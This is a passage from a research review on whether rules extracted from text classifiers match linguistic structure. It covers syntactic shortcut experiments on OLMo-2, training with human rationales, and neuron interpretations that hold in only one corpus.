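A probe that finds negation in a classifier's internal states is not evidence of a shortcut, because a classifier has to register the "not" in "not good" to represent the phrase correctly. When Joshi and colleagues balanced the training data so that negation no longer predicted the label, a probe detected negation slightly more accurately than before (87.8% compared with 86.7%).

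### A sentence pattern tied to the wrong thing

Shaib and colleagues built a dataset to measure how strongly a model can come to rely on an irrelevant grammatical pattern. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as a person's occupation or a book's author, and gave each kind of fact its own sequence of parts of speech, keeping the wording neutral. One sentence for countries was "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 such examples and had them fill in the missing name in sentences.

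The models then received facts either in their usual pattern or in the pattern of a different kind of fact. Both patterns meant only that two things were related, so the change should have had little effect on a model that relied on meaning. The table shows the share of correct answers, first for the usual pattern and then for the other.

| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
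|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Key words replaced with synonyms | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Key words replaced with antonyms | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

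Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when a familiar sentence pattern appeared with the wrong kind of fact, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Antonyms made almost no difference in the usual pattern, so the models made little use of the information the sentence gave about the two things.

By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that relied on syntax should have scored high on the random words, because they preserved the sequence of parts of speech. But accuracy in the usual pattern was at most 24%, so the models had probably learned a mixture of sentence pattern and plausible wording.

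Their results for existing models are weaker evidence. The scores of 85% and 48% cited earlier for OLMo-2-7B on sentiment come from a comparison that counted a prompt pattern as "in-domain" for a text if the model had already labelled that text correctly with it, and as "cross-domain" otherwise. Some gap would therefore appear even if the model just did worse on some combinations of text and prompt than on others. Shaib and colleagues also call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they don't know whether those models were trained on the prompts they tested.

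The experiment with planted patterns still shows the danger for an expert comparison, because the link between pattern and subject came entirely from how Shaib and colleagues built the data. An investigator can expose such a link by pairing each pattern with each label and checking whether accuracy depends on the combination.

### A sound rule that experts do not know

A learned rule can also be new to an expert, as seven English rules were to AUTOLEX's expert. A rule that is missing from the reference may be sound, but it needs stronger evidence than one that linguists have already described.

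Suppose the film-review classifier labels a review negative when the reviewer says what the film could have been, as in "The ending could have been moving". The experts' reference for sentiment lists negations and opinion words, but not this construction. After edits confirm that the classifier uses this rule, the investigator still has to find out whether the rule is a good reason for the label.

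Stability across different sources is one kind of evidence. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) describes the principle that a model should learn only relationships that hold in all the environments its training data come from. For texts, these environments include encyclopaedias, news and social media. If "could have been" goes with negative verdicts in newspapers, on fan sites and in restaurant reviews, the pattern is less likely to be an accident of one collection. But stability isn't proof, since a link between "Spielberg" and praise might also hold on every film site.

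Changing the property itself gives better evidence. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not affect the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse it. The investigator can write pairs such as "The ending could have been moving" and "The ending was moving", and ask readers who don't know the hypothesis to label them. If readers usually label the two sentences in a pair differently, the construction affects the label. Neither sentence contains a negation or a negative word, so known cues cannot explain the difference. Linguists can then help explain it by pointing out that saying an ending could have been moving usually implies that it wasn't.

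This test is impossible when the label is a fact about the writer. Rewriting an essay does not change its author's first language, so the correct label would stay the same whichever words were changed, including "infact" and "diferent". When the label causes the text, Eisenstein suggests asking instead whether the text would have been different if the label had been different. Researchers cannot assign people a new first language, but they can compare suitable groups. For the Korean writers' "however", they could compare Korean speakers who learned English from different textbooks, and compare Korean speakers with speakers of other languages who used the same textbook. If the use of "however" depends on the textbook rather than the first language, the rule may still identify Korean writers in that collection, but it isn't evidence of transfer.

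### Does agreement predict accuracy on new texts?

If agreement with human reasoning showed that a classifier had learned the task properly, classifiers that agree more with people should do better on unfamiliar texts. The closest research is on rationales, and most of it trains models to agree with people instead of measuring agreement that arises without such training.

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, added a penalty to the usual loss for importance scores that differ from human markings:

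$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \Phi(\hat{r}, r)$$

Here r contains a 1 for each word that people marked and a 0 for every other word, r̂ contains the model's importance scores, Φ measures the difference between them, and λ determines how much that difference counts. The experiments covered three ways of obtaining the scores and six measures of difference. The sentiment models were trained on SST, a collection of short film-review excerpts, and the inference models on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations. The table shows selected results in per cent, as accuracy for sentiment and F1 for MNLI.

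| Importance scores and penalty | SST (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 46.2 |
| Gradient times input, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 52.4 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 50.3 |
| Gradient times input, ranking of words | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 55.3 |
| Learned importance scores, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 40.9 |

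None of the 18 combinations was significantly better than the baseline on familiar texts. On new texts, many did better and some did much worse. The ranking penalty gave the best result on MNLI but lowered accuracy on all three unfamiliar sentiment collections. The gain of about 6 points on long film reviews is uncertain, because each setting had only three training runs and accuracy without rationales had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across those runs.

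The gains may not require people to mark individual texts. When Joshi, Chan and colleagues marked words automatically using general lists of opinion words, the model with gradient scores and absolute error reached 95.8% on long film reviews, slightly above the 95.5% with human markings. Most of the gain may have come from directing the model towards opinion words.

Other attempts to train on rationales have also had mixed results:

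- Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, studied models that first select part of a text and then base their answer on it. They inserted misleading sentences, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review. Under such attacks, models trained on human rationales lost 4 to 10 points more accuracy than similar models trained without them.
- In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022), models learned to write explanations with their answers. This sometimes reduced their reliance on spurious cues when training data were scarce, but tended to increase it when there were more data.
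- *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that rationales helped BERT on texts from another domain. However, how informative the rationales were did not predict whether they would improve classification.
- With medical reports, expert rationales did not consistently improve performance, according to *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025). Extra reports raised the models' agreement with the experts about as much as the rationales did.

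An investigator with a finished classifier needs to know whether high agreement is a sign that it will work well on new texts. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) tested models trained on SST-2 on reviews from Amazon, IMDB, Yelp and another collection of film reviews. No measure taken on SST-2, including several measures of agreement with human rationales, correlated with accuracy on the new data.

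*VisFIS* (2022) found a similar result for models that answer questions about images. Measures of whether a model was right for the right reasons predicted its accuracy on unfamiliar data no better than its ordinary accuracy did. In models with low average agreement, the explanations that differed most from people's also tended to be unfaithful, though the answers were still often right. This may be one reason for the result, since low agreement can reflect a poor explanation rather than a poor model.

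Other findings are more favourable, but limited. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024), hate-speech classifiers that agreed more with people generally did better on a second dataset, though worse on the original one. The gain for the model chosen for closer analysis was only 0.47%. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) found that models with more acceptable written explanations usually had better F1 scores across 19 unfamiliar datasets. But the acceptability scores were calculated using the correct labels, so explanations for wrong answers probably scored badly, which alone would produce part of the correlation. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, the model closest to human rationales was also the most accurate, but the comparison covered three models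 on familiar data.

The negative results are more relevant here, because they compare agreement on familiar data with accuracy on new data. A match with a carefully chosen linguistic structure might still predict accuracy on new data better than a match with marked words does, since marking words leaves out how they combine. For now, an investigator who wants to know whether a classifier works on new texts should test it on some.

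### A reading that holds in only one collection

The interpretation of a rule can also fail on new texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the BERT neuron which seemed to detect questions about songs on Quora responded most strongly to sentences with dates on Wikipedia. Across four collections, the neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

One reason is that each collection contains only a narrow range of possible sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, using only BERT's representation of it. The ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly in one collection may therefore be very different from those in another. The ranges of these top activation strengths overlapped in only 38% of comparisons.

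They distinguish concepts that become more common along a neuron's scale in all kinds of text from concepts that do so in only one collection. As a rough test, they checked whether individual words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27.0% of word-neuron pairs in novels and 22.7% in Wikipedia passages, but only 5.9% of pairs changed in the same direction in both. If the two collections were unrelated, about 3.1% would do so. Some patterns therefore carry over, but most of those found in one collection do not.

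Rule extraction faces the same risk, although the BERT in this experiment had not been trained for a particular task and a classifier's neurons might behave more consistently. An extracted rule set is a simplified model of the classifier, and *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) warns that common ways of interpreting models can lead to misleading conclusions. An investigator who has found the negation rule in film reviews should measure its fidelity again on restaurant or product reviews, and repeat the edits there. If fidelity drops sharply, the rule describes the classifier only on film reviews, even if linguists recognise it.

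### What each outcome permits

The table assumes that the investigator chose the structure in advance and measured the match against a suitable chance baseline.

| Match with the expert reference | Does the classifier use the rule? | Does the rule bear on the label? | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Not tested | Yes | Rule and structure coincide in these texts. The classifier may use either, or something else that occurs with them. |
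| Strong | Yes, in several sources | Yes | The classifier uses the structure in texts of these kinds. |
| Strong | Yes, but tested in only one source | Yes | The classifier uses the structure in that source. Elsewhere it may follow a different rule. |
| Strong | Yes | No, as with formal wording | The classifier has learned a shortcut that linguists can describe. |
| Strong | Edits have no effect, in a test large enough to detect one | Yes | The classifier does not need the rule when other evidence supports the label, as with the opinion words in UNMASK's test. It may need it in other texts. |
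| Partial: the word "not" without what it applies to | Yes, even where the word is misleading | Only in combination with other words | The classifier uses part of the structure and will make mistakes where word and structure diverge. |
| None | Yes, in several sources | Yes, according to readers who did not know the hypothesis | The rule is sound, and the reference is incomplete. |
| None | Yes | No, as with Spielberg's name | The classifier has learned a shortcut. |
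| None | Fidelity is low, or the tests are inconclusive | Unknown | The extraction has not produced a usable description. What the classifier has learned remains open. |
| Unclear: experts disagree, or accept decoys as often as real rules | Yes | Unknown | The classifier uses the rule, but the experts' answers do not show whether it corresponds to a linguistic structure. |
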